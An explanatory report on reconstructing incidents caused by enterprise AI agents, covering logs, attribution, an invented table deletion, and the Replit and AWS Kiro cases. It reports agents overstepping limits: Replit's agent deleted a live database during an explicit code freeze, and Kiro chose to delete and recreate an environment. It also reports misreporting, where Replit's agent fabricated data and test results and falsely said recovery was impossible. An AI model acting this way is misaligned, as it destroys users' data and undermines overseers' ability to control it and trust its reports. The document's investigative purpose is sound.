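# How Incidents Caused by Enterprise AI Agents Were Reconstructed

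## What records an AI agent leaves and how an incident is rebuilt from them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to software. Companies run agents to write code, manage cloud servers, answer email and search internal files. Each command, such as a database query, a file read or a web request, is known as a tool call, and its result goes back to the model before it writes the next one. When an agent deletes data, exposes files or enters a system without permission, someone has to reconstruct what it did. The reconstruction should produce a dated sequence of actions and causes, with a record supporting each step.

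The operator is the organisation or person that starts the agent and gives it its task and access. A provider supplies the model, the agent product or the platform the agent acts on, and one incident can involve several providers. The affected party is whoever lost data, service or confidentiality, and is sometimes the operator.

Computer systems mostly record which account took an action, not who was using it, which makes incidents harder to reconstruct. A company gives an agent access to a service through a token, a string that lets software act there with a set of permissions. If the token belongs to an employee, the service's log will show a valid account performing a permitted action, but not whether the employee or the agent did it, or why. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a frequent result when agents act on a user's behalf, and according to *Five Primitives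 for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the confusion carries into every later log that depends on the same credential. Attribution, or establishing which agent, account, person or organisation an action came from, therefore requires more than the damaged system's log.

Services can close part of this gap. A token can name both the user and the agent acting for that user. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, keeps an audit log to show who accessed or changed what, and when. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) documents fields in that log that mark an actor as an AI agent and link the event to the agent's session. But the entries must still exist when someone looks for them, and GitHub's enterprise cloud product keeps those for Git events for seven days.

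### From instruction to effect

A tool call starts with a task from a person, a schedule or another program. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, combines the task with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages and any files or web pages the agent has already read. The model receives all of this as one long text, its context. Any part of the context can affect what the model writes next, which is why prompt injection works. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent treats it as instructions.

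The model then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command, often inside a sandbox (an isolated computer), and attaches the token that the target service requires. The service checks the token's permissions, carries out the command, usually writes a line in its own log, and returns a result. The scaffold adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message about what it has done.

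These steps can leave seven kinds of record.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Could the agent alter it? | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Operator; also the provider, if it hosts the agent | Rarely, if a separate chat or ticket system holds it | What someone asked for, and when | That the agent followed it |
| Transcript: the agent-side record of a run, with instructions, model text, tool calls and results | Operator or agent provider | Yes, if it sits on a disk the agent can write to | The order of the agent's steps | That the outside system really changed |
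| Chain of thought | Model provider; the operator may get full text, a summary or nothing | The model writes it in the first place | What reasoning the model put into words | What caused the action |
| Tool call and result | Operator, in the transcript or a separate scaffold log | As for the transcript; a separate log is harder to reach | The exact command and the reply | Who authorised it |
| Token use | The service that accepts the token, and any gateway on the way | Not normally | Which credential and permissions the request carried | Who or what was using the token |
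| System-side log: a record made by the system acted upon | Whoever runs the database, cloud or mail service | Only with administrator rights there | That an action happened, at a given time, under a given account | The reason for it |
| The changed data | Affected party or its platform provider | Yes; altering it was the action | The extent of the loss, by comparison with a backup | When, how or by whose hand |

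The transcript holds the most information of these records. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own machine, by copying the disk after each action and comparing successive copies. OpenClaw's transcript gives each tool call and its result the same identifier, so an investigator can match them. Separate runtime logs record the same calls, so a call that appears only in the logs suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. This check works only for recent calls, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Neither source preserves the full context that the model received, so an investigator has to piece it together from dated files.

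An agent's chain of thought is weaker evidence of motive than it appears. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Evaluations have also found that models frequently leave out cues that shaped their answers. A chain of thought can suggest where to look, but it should not be the only evidence of why an agent acted.

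The agent's closing message deserves even less trust. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, and found that a message mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions don't prove dishonesty, since summaries are meant to leave things out, and the study draws no conclusion about false claims because its automatic check for them disagreed too often with a human reader. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does report false claims, citing an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts unfaithful claims by type, and 7.4% of those it sorted presented a guess or an observation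 as an established cause. Such claims are a problem after an incident, because people ask the agent why it acted as it did and get a fluent answer that may be only a guess.

Who keeps a record also affects how far it can be trusted. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that, with ordinary logging, a party writes, stores and displays the evidence about its own conduct. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens. The crew may be honest, but a reader of the logbook still has to trust them. A database company's log is therefore good independent evidence about a customer's agent, but much weaker evidence about the company's own safeguards.

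### An invented deletion

In an invented incident, Dana, an employee at a small online retailer, asks an agent to delete leftover test tables from the shop's database. Less than 90 seconds later, the customer table is gone. Five systems each hold one relevant line.

| Time | System | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Chat tool | user dana, session S-41: "Delete the leftover test tables" |
| 14:03:31 | Agent transcript | session S-41, call c-9: DROP TABLE customers; time-out, no result |
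| 14:03:31 | Gateway | call c-9 sent on as request r-7702, token ending 8c1 |
| 14:03:32 | Database audit log | request r-7702, token ending 8c1, account shop-maint: DROP TABLE customers, success |
| 14:03:34 | Web shop error log | table "customers" not found |

The DROP TABLE command deletes a table and everything in it. The gateway is a program that passes the agent's commands to the database and attaches the token.

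The session number links Dana's request to the agent's command, and the call number links that command to the gateway's request. The request number and the token link the gateway's entry to the deletion in the database. The web shop's error shares no identifier with the other records, so only the time and the table's name link it to the deletion. Clocks on separate machines can disagree, but here the times and table name match closely enough to leave little doubt.

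Without the gateway's line, the database would still show that the account shop-maint deleted the table, and the transcript would still show the agent issuing that command a second earlier. But if one of Dana's colleagues and a nightly script used the same token, either of them could have deleted the table instead. The agent's call timed out without a reply, so the transcript would look the same whether or not its command reached the database. The agent would still be by far the most likely source of the deletion, but investigators would have to infer this because they would no longer have the record that established it.

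In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of removal on 64 saved agent runs in a simulated bank. In one run the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3" as its source. A separate table linked "in-3" to the file read that had returned the bill. Two language models then had to identify the record the agent had cited, sometimes with that table and sometimes without it. In 28 cases the evidence without the table did not support any answer, and the right response was to say so. One of the models, Sonnet, named a record anyway in 26 of those cases and was right in 22. It had seen nothing that could distinguish the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones, and an investigator who relies on plausibility has the same problem. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

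### Four findings that people run together

The five lines only partly solve the invented case. The database's audit log shows what was done, and the shared identifiers show which agent and account did it. None of the lines explains why the agent mistook a customer table for test data. They also don't settle who is responsible for the loss, which may be Dana, whoever gave a clean-up agent the power to delete any table, or the company that sold the agent.

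Attribution gets harder when agents hand work to one another. Each program in the chain may present a valid identity while the link back to the task that a human authorised is lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, but cautions that the sample may not be representative. Attribution is harder still when the agent belongs to a stranger. According to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) in *Who Owns This Agent?*, the affected service sees the harmful actions, the model's provider holds logs that lead to a customer account, and the operator controls the software in between. Neither the service nor the provider can link the actions to the account from its own records.

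Running the agent again will often not reveal why it acted as it did. When Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same reminder request under conditions they had fixed as far as they could, it could either create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks. A rerun may therefore succeed even if the agent caused the incident, or fail for a different reason than the original run did.

Investigators may also be unable to obtain the useful evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by what they can access. The model's owner has its internal parameters and training data. A firm that deploys someone else's model has prompts, logs and tool calls. An outsider may have only inputs and outputs, and often cannot verify that the model available for testing is the version that acted. The authors conclude that the evidence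 that best explains a cause is often the hardest for the party first harmed to obtain. They base this on a hypothetical financial adviser, and nobody has yet tested their procedure across a body of real investigations.

A record can show who granted a permission, but responsibility also depends on whether that person should have granted it, which is a question of policy, contract or law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, recommends that investigators examine the institutional choices around deployment as well as the technical failure, just as aviation investigators examine maintenance schedules and training.

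### What an investigator needs to know

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation and industrial safety the idea that an accident has a chain of causes. They identify three kinds of cause that an investigator can check for. System factors, which are present wherever the agent runs, are its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague task, a tool with more access than the work requires, or a prompt injection. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes close to the harm in the chain, where the agent overlooks or misinterprets an input, makes a bad decision, or carries out a good decision badly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

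All three could apply to Dana's table. The scaffold may have allowed deletions without a person's approval, the token gave permission to delete any table, and the agent mistook live data for leftover data. Each suggests a different fix, often by a different party.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. A user's prompt is relevant only to contextual causes, while the model's reasoning text and actions are relevant to every kind of cause. Under their framework, incident reports should include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Companies should also keep other records for investigators who ask: the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

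Much of this depends on whether companies have kept the records and are willing to share them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to keep none unless the law required it. Public incident databases, which rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, hold almost none of the material that the framework calls for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to improve on them by requiring each entry to include information about the agent's mechanism. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent.

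The closest thing to a successor is the reporting scheme for security incidents in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts. It extends the earlier framework to cover reads and writes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation from whoever started the task. It includes the identity behind each tool call, which directly addresses the problem of the shared token. It also separates the autonomy that a design allows from the autonomy the agent actually had at the time, because one person may approve each command while another leaves the same product running unattended.

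From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events and the logs to be kept for at least six months. It prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may pass before anyone notices a slow compromise, and they warn that a compromised agent may manipulate the logs.

The eight cases that follow date from 2025 and 2026. In some the companies published a great deal, in others very little. Each case has to answer the same four questions:

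1. What happened, in what order, and which steps do the parties dispute?
2. Which record settled it, and who held that record?
3. Which record was missing, whether because nobody made it, nobody kept it or nobody released it?
4. Who accepted responsibility or had it placed on them, and on what grounds?

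## Replit, July 2025: a deleted database and an agent that misreported it

Replit runs a browser-based platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database behind an app that Jason Lemkin was building there. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start business-software companies. The agent told him that nobody could recover the data, but he then restored it with the platform's rollback feature.

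Lemkin was both the operator and the affected party. Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, so it was best placed to hold the records an investigator would want. The models came from Anthropic. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* identifies them as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Nine days of building

Nearly everything public about the trial comes from Lemkin's posts on X and the screenshots he attached to them. Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, dates the first posts to 11 July, when Lemkin gave himself 30 days to build a working app. He later explained in SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* that he wanted a database of executives' contact details. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he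 had a prototype within hours, and by 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had also run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan.

The agent was causing problems well before the deletion. By day four, according to Gil's outline, it was overwriting parts of the app unasked, producing false reports and filling the database with fictional people. On day eight Lemkin complained that it had spent the whole day hiding bugs behind fake data and had misreported the result of a unit test (a check that one piece of code behaves as intended). In one of the fake reports, the agent stated that almost every system was working, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In a later video Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

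The evidence for the fabrications is Lemkin's word and his screenshots. Some coverage also changed the order of events. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes the agent fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. In the day-by-day accounts, the agent faked the data before the deletion, to cover up bugs.

By then Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The freeze was written in replit.md, a file of standing instructions that prohibited further changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. (The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number just after a mention of the fictional people,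 so he may have been talking about invented data.) The warnings were only text in the model's context and could not block a command, so the agent could still write to the database. Preview, testing and production all shared that database, so a command issued during development reached live data.

On Friday 18 July Lemkin announced the deletion in a post headed "Vibe Coding Day 9", which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces. The post describes the previous day, when he and the agent rewrote the app's core pages before the database disappeared. That is presumably why Gil puts the deletion on day eight, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says Lemkin discovered it on day nine. Both can be right, since another of Lemkin's posts suggests that the data vanished between two sessions, though nobody has published the hour of the deletion.

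The usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, came from the agent's answers to Lemkin. SaaStr later repeated them as its own and did not mention a count of the restored records. According to heise online, Lemkin said that the data was real but the app was only a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

He reported the successful rollback by 19 July and went back to building the same day. On 20 July he wrote that tools like Replit offered no way to enforce a code freeze. Seconds later, by his account, the agent broke the freeze again.

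### What the agent wrote about the deletion

The screenshots show the agent's account changing as Lemkin questioned it. It first said that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login, and it mentioned no command of its own. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest transcription of what followed. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission, that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database, and that it had thought the command safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

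Drizzle is a library that connects an app's code to its database. Its push function compares the tables described in the code with those in the database, then changes the database to match the code. The command the agent named runs whatever script the project has saved as db:push, which would normally be this function.

The sequence of events in the agent's confession seems inconsistent. If the database already looked empty when the agent ran the command, something else had emptied it. And if Drizzle had found nothing to change, the push should have left the data alone. The account could still be consistent if an earlier command cleared the tables, if the agent's first query failed and only made them look empty, or if the push ran twice with different results. Determining which happened would require the database's log or the full transcript. Gil and Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As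 AI Wipes Entire Database* nevertheless reported the push command as the cause.

Lemkin's questions also shaped the agent's answers. When he asked whether it had deleted "our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", it said yes and repeated his wording almost exactly, which adds very little evidence. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it rated them 95.

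An investigator could have tested most of what the agent wrote against something outside the chat.

| What the agent wrote | What could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the database is gone and rollback is impossible | Trying the rollback | False |
| The deletion destroyed months of work | The dates of Lemkin's posts | Doubtful: he had been building for about nine days |
| It deleted the production data | Replit's logs | Replit's chief executive confirmed it, but published no log |
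| The command was npm run db:push | The database log and the project's script file | Neither is public |
| The loss was 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | A count of the restored tables | Nobody has published one |
| It acted because it panicked | No known record | Untested |

### What the rollback proved

A restore brought the data back, which disproved the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database. Nobody had to trust the agent or interpret its wording to establish this. The evidence for the restore is Lemkin's account, and he had little reason to invent it, since recovering the data made his complaint less serious. His account also fits Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack found already described a rollback that reverts database changes along with code.

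SaaStr wrote that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". The claim also appeared in the press as fact. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back, but a few lines later quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, on the company's backups and one-click restore.

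Lemkin called the claim a lie. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That is plausible, because a model without those docs is likely to rely on what is true of databases in general, where deleted data is gone unless someone kept a backup. SaaStr's own list of causes includes both deception and the missing documentation. The missing documentation is enough to explain the false statement, and no public evidence points to another cause.

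The rollback could not show which command removed the data, and it may have erased some evidence. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback also discards any "AI conversation context" from after the checkpoint. If Lemkin's rollback did that, his project no longer contained the exchange about the deletion, and his screenshots became the best copy outside Replit. Anyone in his position should export the chat and the database log before rolling back.

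### Why an agent's account of itself is weak evidence

When a model is asked why it did something, it generates new text, as it does for any other question. If the tool call is still in its context, the model can quote it, but an investigator could also read it directly. If the scaffold has removed the call, the model will often generate a plausible account instead. The model answering may also not be the one that acted. Lemkin had apparently switched from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 to save money and time, and a model that takes over a session ends up explaining commands that another model wrote.

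Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that chance also matters, since identical prompts can produce different answers about what a model can do. "Rollback is impossible" was such an answer, and Lemkin might have received a different one if he had asked again in a fresh session.

Researchers have tested how well models explain themselves in experiments where the researchers know the true cause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. The sum was right, but the explanation did not describe what the model had done. This is a single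 small example, but an unusually clear one, because the researchers could compare the explanation with the process.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is no more reliable than a brief one. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, and an explanation requested afterwards is further removed from the decision.

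A model can also accept responsibility for something it did not do. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the matching concept in the model's internal activity before the inserted word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. The paper also found some real self-knowledge, as Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named a planted concept in about 20% of trials.

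None of these experiments involved an agent explaining a lost database, so their percentages don't give the odds that Replit's agent was right about db:push. The 2026 studies of coding agents' work reports are closer to Lemkin's situation, and they also found agents presenting guesses as established causes.

A confessional tone makes all this easy to forget. People tend to believe an admission because the speaker risks something by making it, but an agent has no job or reputation to lose. The same caution applies to the "written confession" from the agent that wiped PocketOS's database in 2026, which lifeof_jer described on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

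Such an account is still useful as a list of things to look up. Replit's agent named a command, a library and a message that the library had supposedly printed, and anyone with the logs could search for all three. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a similar check, made after a coding agent emptied the company's production database. The company compared the time of the wipe in the agent's log with the first new user record in the empty database. That record had appeared 72 seconds after the logged wipe, which made the agent's log believable.

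Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* recommends asking chatbots how confident they are, because an answer given with low confidence probably shouldn't be trusted. High confidence is not a similar guide to reliability, and in the published screenshots the agent expresses no doubt that the data was beyond recovery.

Lemkin reached much the same view. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that "it was wrong". He more likely meant the agent's claim that the data was gone for good than its claim to have deleted the database, since Replit had confirmed the deletion by then.

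### The records that stayed private

On 20 July Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. Replit does not appear to have published one. It did publish blog posts about the remedies. In one, it introduced separate databases for development and production. Another, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, covers checkpoints, rollback and the agent's use of documentation. Neither post explains the events of July.

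The database log is the most serious gap, because it could show whether the push command removed the rows. The project's script file would show what db:push ran. The full transcript would show what the agent saw before it acted, whether its later answers drew on a tool call still in its context, and which model was running at each point.

Lemkin, like Replit, held material back. The Stack noted that he never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, although his thread promised readers all his conversations with the agent. SaaStr later called for audit trails covering every decision an AI agent makes, so that compliance teams can understand "exactly what the AI did and why", but no such trail is public for its own incident.

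That leaves Masad's confirmation as the best public evidence that the agent deleted the data. Replit could check its own systems, and admitting the deletion didn't benefit the company. But Masad opened by saying that the company had seen Lemkin's post, and he didn't say what Replit had examined in the two days since. His confirmation makes the deletion almost certain but doesn't explain its cause.

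### How the blame fell

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf. He wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database", which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". This puts the fault in the platform's design, which let an agent doing development work reach live data. He promised Lemkin a refund, though no report gives the amount. He did not blame Lemkin or Anthropic, and he did not mention the fabricated data and test results.

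Replit started separating the two databases over that weekend, before any postmortem could have been finished. It didn't need a postmortem to justify this change, because an agent that cannot write to the live database cannot wipe it, whichever command it runs. The company also began making the agent search Replit's documentation and building a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their code. By 2026 the agent was reading live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Production databases*. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Searching the documentation should help the agent answer questions about rollback, but it does little to stop the agent from misreporting its own test results.

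Others thought Lemkin was to blame. The Stack faulted him for trusting a model's word over the manual, and thought "production" was too grand a word for a hastily built pet project. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone" and that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already know. SaaStr partly agreed, admitting it had never occurred to the company that preview and development would share a single database with the live app. In his later essay, Lemkin said his own mistakes included trusting the agent blindly, having no fallback plan and not making manual backups. The app still hadn't launched when he wrote the essay.

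How much of the criticism of Lemkin is fair depends on whom Replit was selling to. It advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with "0 coding skills" who had built software on it. A customer like that has no reason to ask whether preview and production share a database, and would naturally ask the agent when something breaks. It is therefore hard to blame Lemkin much for the deletion. It is fairer to blame him for not keeping his own copy of the data, because exporting a contact list takes no programming skill.

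Replit's current terms do not make clear who would have to respond if a similar incident happened again. According to its documentation, Replit responds to incidents in its platform, and customers respond to those that originate in their own projects, code or data. The July 2025 incident fits both descriptions because Replit's agent deleted the data while working inside a customer's project.

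## Amazon Web Services, December 2025: an outage whose internal report stayed private

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, stopped working for customers in part of mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes. Amazon accepted that Kiro was involved but denied that it caused the outage, whereas Replit had admitted that its agent deleted a customer's data and had blamed its own platform. Amazon had built the agent, run it and operated the service that failed, so it held nearly every record an outsider would need to reconstruct the incident.

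### Two accounts of one outage

The outage became widely known on 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter. As The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

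Amazon published a rebuttal within about a day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The rebuttal describes the affected area as one of AWS's 39 regions worldwide, while an AWS statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes it as one of two regions in mainland China. Both are correct, but the second better conveys what the outage meant for customers there.

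The two accounts agree that an interruption in December affected a cost-management service and that an engineer was using Kiro. Amazon told the Financial Times that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts also indicate that Amazon reviewed the incident internally. They differ on the following points.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
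| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description |
| Supervision | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention" | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; nothing on whether it asked this time |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory peer review introduced afterwards |
| Cause | Errors involving AI tools | A misconfigured role |
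| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of its coding assistants | Nothing that affected AWS |

Amazon directly contradicts the newspaper only in the last two rows. It quickly corrected the report on the second incident but did not dispute the deletion, so Kiro probably did delete the environment.

Amazon does not deny that there was a second incident. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of Amazon. But a senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times of "at least two production outages", calling them "small but entirely foreseeable". Nobody has published the name of the second system or the date it failed, so outsiders cannot check either account.

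### An agent with its engineer's permissions

AWS controls access through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. A coding agent such as Kiro runs on a developer's machine and uses whatever credentials the developer has configured. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Kiro could therefore delete a production environment if the engineer's role allowed it.

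AWS warns customers about this arrangement on its security blog. It explains that developers' roles are often broad because human judgment serves as a safeguard. An engineer allowed to delete everything can usually recognise a live system and leave it alone. An agent with the same role "operates at machine speed without human judgment", so AWS says customers should assume that it may use any permission it has. The post lists Kiro among these tools, but it is undated, so it cannot show what AWS's engineers knew in December.

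Two kinds of approval could have stopped the deletion. Kiro prompts its user for authorisation before acting, but users can configure which actions it may take. According to the Financial Times, a second engineer would normally also have had to approve the change, but the engineers in both incidents could proceed without that approval. Kiro's prompt protects against a bad plan only if the engineer reads the plan carefully, but a second reviewer can also catch the engineer's mistakes. Amazon has not disclosed whether its engineer approved the deletion or had already allowed Kiro to act without asking.

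If Kiro shared its engineer's role, AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, might not distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. The other details CloudTrail records depend on how the agent reached the service. An agent may go through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, or run commands as the engineer would.

| Route of a delete command | Identity in the log | Sign of an agent |
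|---|---|---|
| The engineer types it | Engineer's role | None |
| The agent runs it from the engineer's command line | Engineer's role | None, unless the tool adds its own marker |
| The agent uses an MCP server managed by AWS | Engineer's role | The server's name, in three fields |
| The agent uses an MCP server run by the customer | Whichever role the server takes on | A tag, if the customer has written code to add one |

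The managed servers leave the most reliable sign, because AWS adds it and the caller cannot forge it. But AWS had only just launched them, in preview, at re:Invent 2025, according to another of its security posts. And CloudTrail records the calls they pass on only if the customer has turned on more detailed logging.

AWS News Feed's *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) describes identifiers that the tool already added to its command-line requests. CloudTrail could display these identifiers, and access rules could use them to block changes. They may have made the second incident easier for Amazon to trace than the first. It is not publicly known whether Kiro's commands carried similar identifiers in December.

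A marker would show only that the agent sent the command, which Amazon hardly disputes. Matching Kiro's transcript to CloudTrail records by time could establish that without a marker, and the transcript could also show whether anyone approved the deletion.

### User error or AI error

Much of the dispute is about which condition to call the cause. In the Financial Times's account, the outage involved a role with too many permissions, a change that required no second approval, and an agent that chose to delete the environment. If any one of these had been missing, Cost Explorer would probably have kept running. Amazon calls the role the cause and its critics point to the agent's choice, though both can accept the same sequence of events.

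The label "user error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer who works with a role often didn't set it up. If another team configured this role, the engineer running Kiro may have made a different mistake, or none. Who made the error matters for any discipline or training that follows, and the label can also affect legal liability.

Amazon reviews incidents through a process it calls Correction of Error, which its rebuttal cites as evidence of how seriously it takes such events. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells reviewers to keep asking why, and to treat "human error" as a possible sign that a check was missing. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify only human error without providing training or automation to prevent it. By that standard, "a misconfigured role" is an intermediate answer,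 and a reviewer would still ask why the role had those permissions, why nobody noticed, and why Kiro received all of them.

The internal report may answer those questions. Amazon's method calls for a timeline that begins with the first trigger and explains any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. After the outage, AWS introduced peer review and staff training, so someone evidently looked beyond one engineer's mistake. The Decoder thought that adding these safeguards only after the outage was hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. But peer review restrains both people and agents, so a company would plausibly introduce it whichever it blamed.

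Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025) that the name encourages reviewers to find and fix errors, as though errors explained incidents. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights a fact behind his argument, that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The role at AWS could have been one of these defects, too broad for months without doing harm. If so, it would explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened when it did.

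Amazon attributed a much larger AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Whether Kiro's deletion was a comparable fault depends on what the engineer asked it to do. Deleting the old environment was part of the job if the engineer had asked for a fresh one, but it was a bad decision if the engineer had asked for a small repair.

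Public databases have recorded the dispute differently. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, although the Financial Times's sources said engineers had allowed it to make changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* instead reports the two accounts as competing claims.

### Could any tool have done the same?

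Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". The second claim is almost certainly true, because a role that permits deletion permits it for a script, an agent or an engineer. But that doesn't show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, since an agent could still have made the deletion more likely. AWS's security guidance gives reasons to think agents can do this. For example, an agent might mistake production data for temporary files.

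Widespread use of agents is a better argument for coincidence, but it wouldn't explain an agent choosing the deletion, which is what the Financial Times's sources described. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget. If most developers use an agent every week, agents will be present at many outages they had nothing to do with, sometimes just because one was open on an engineer's screen.

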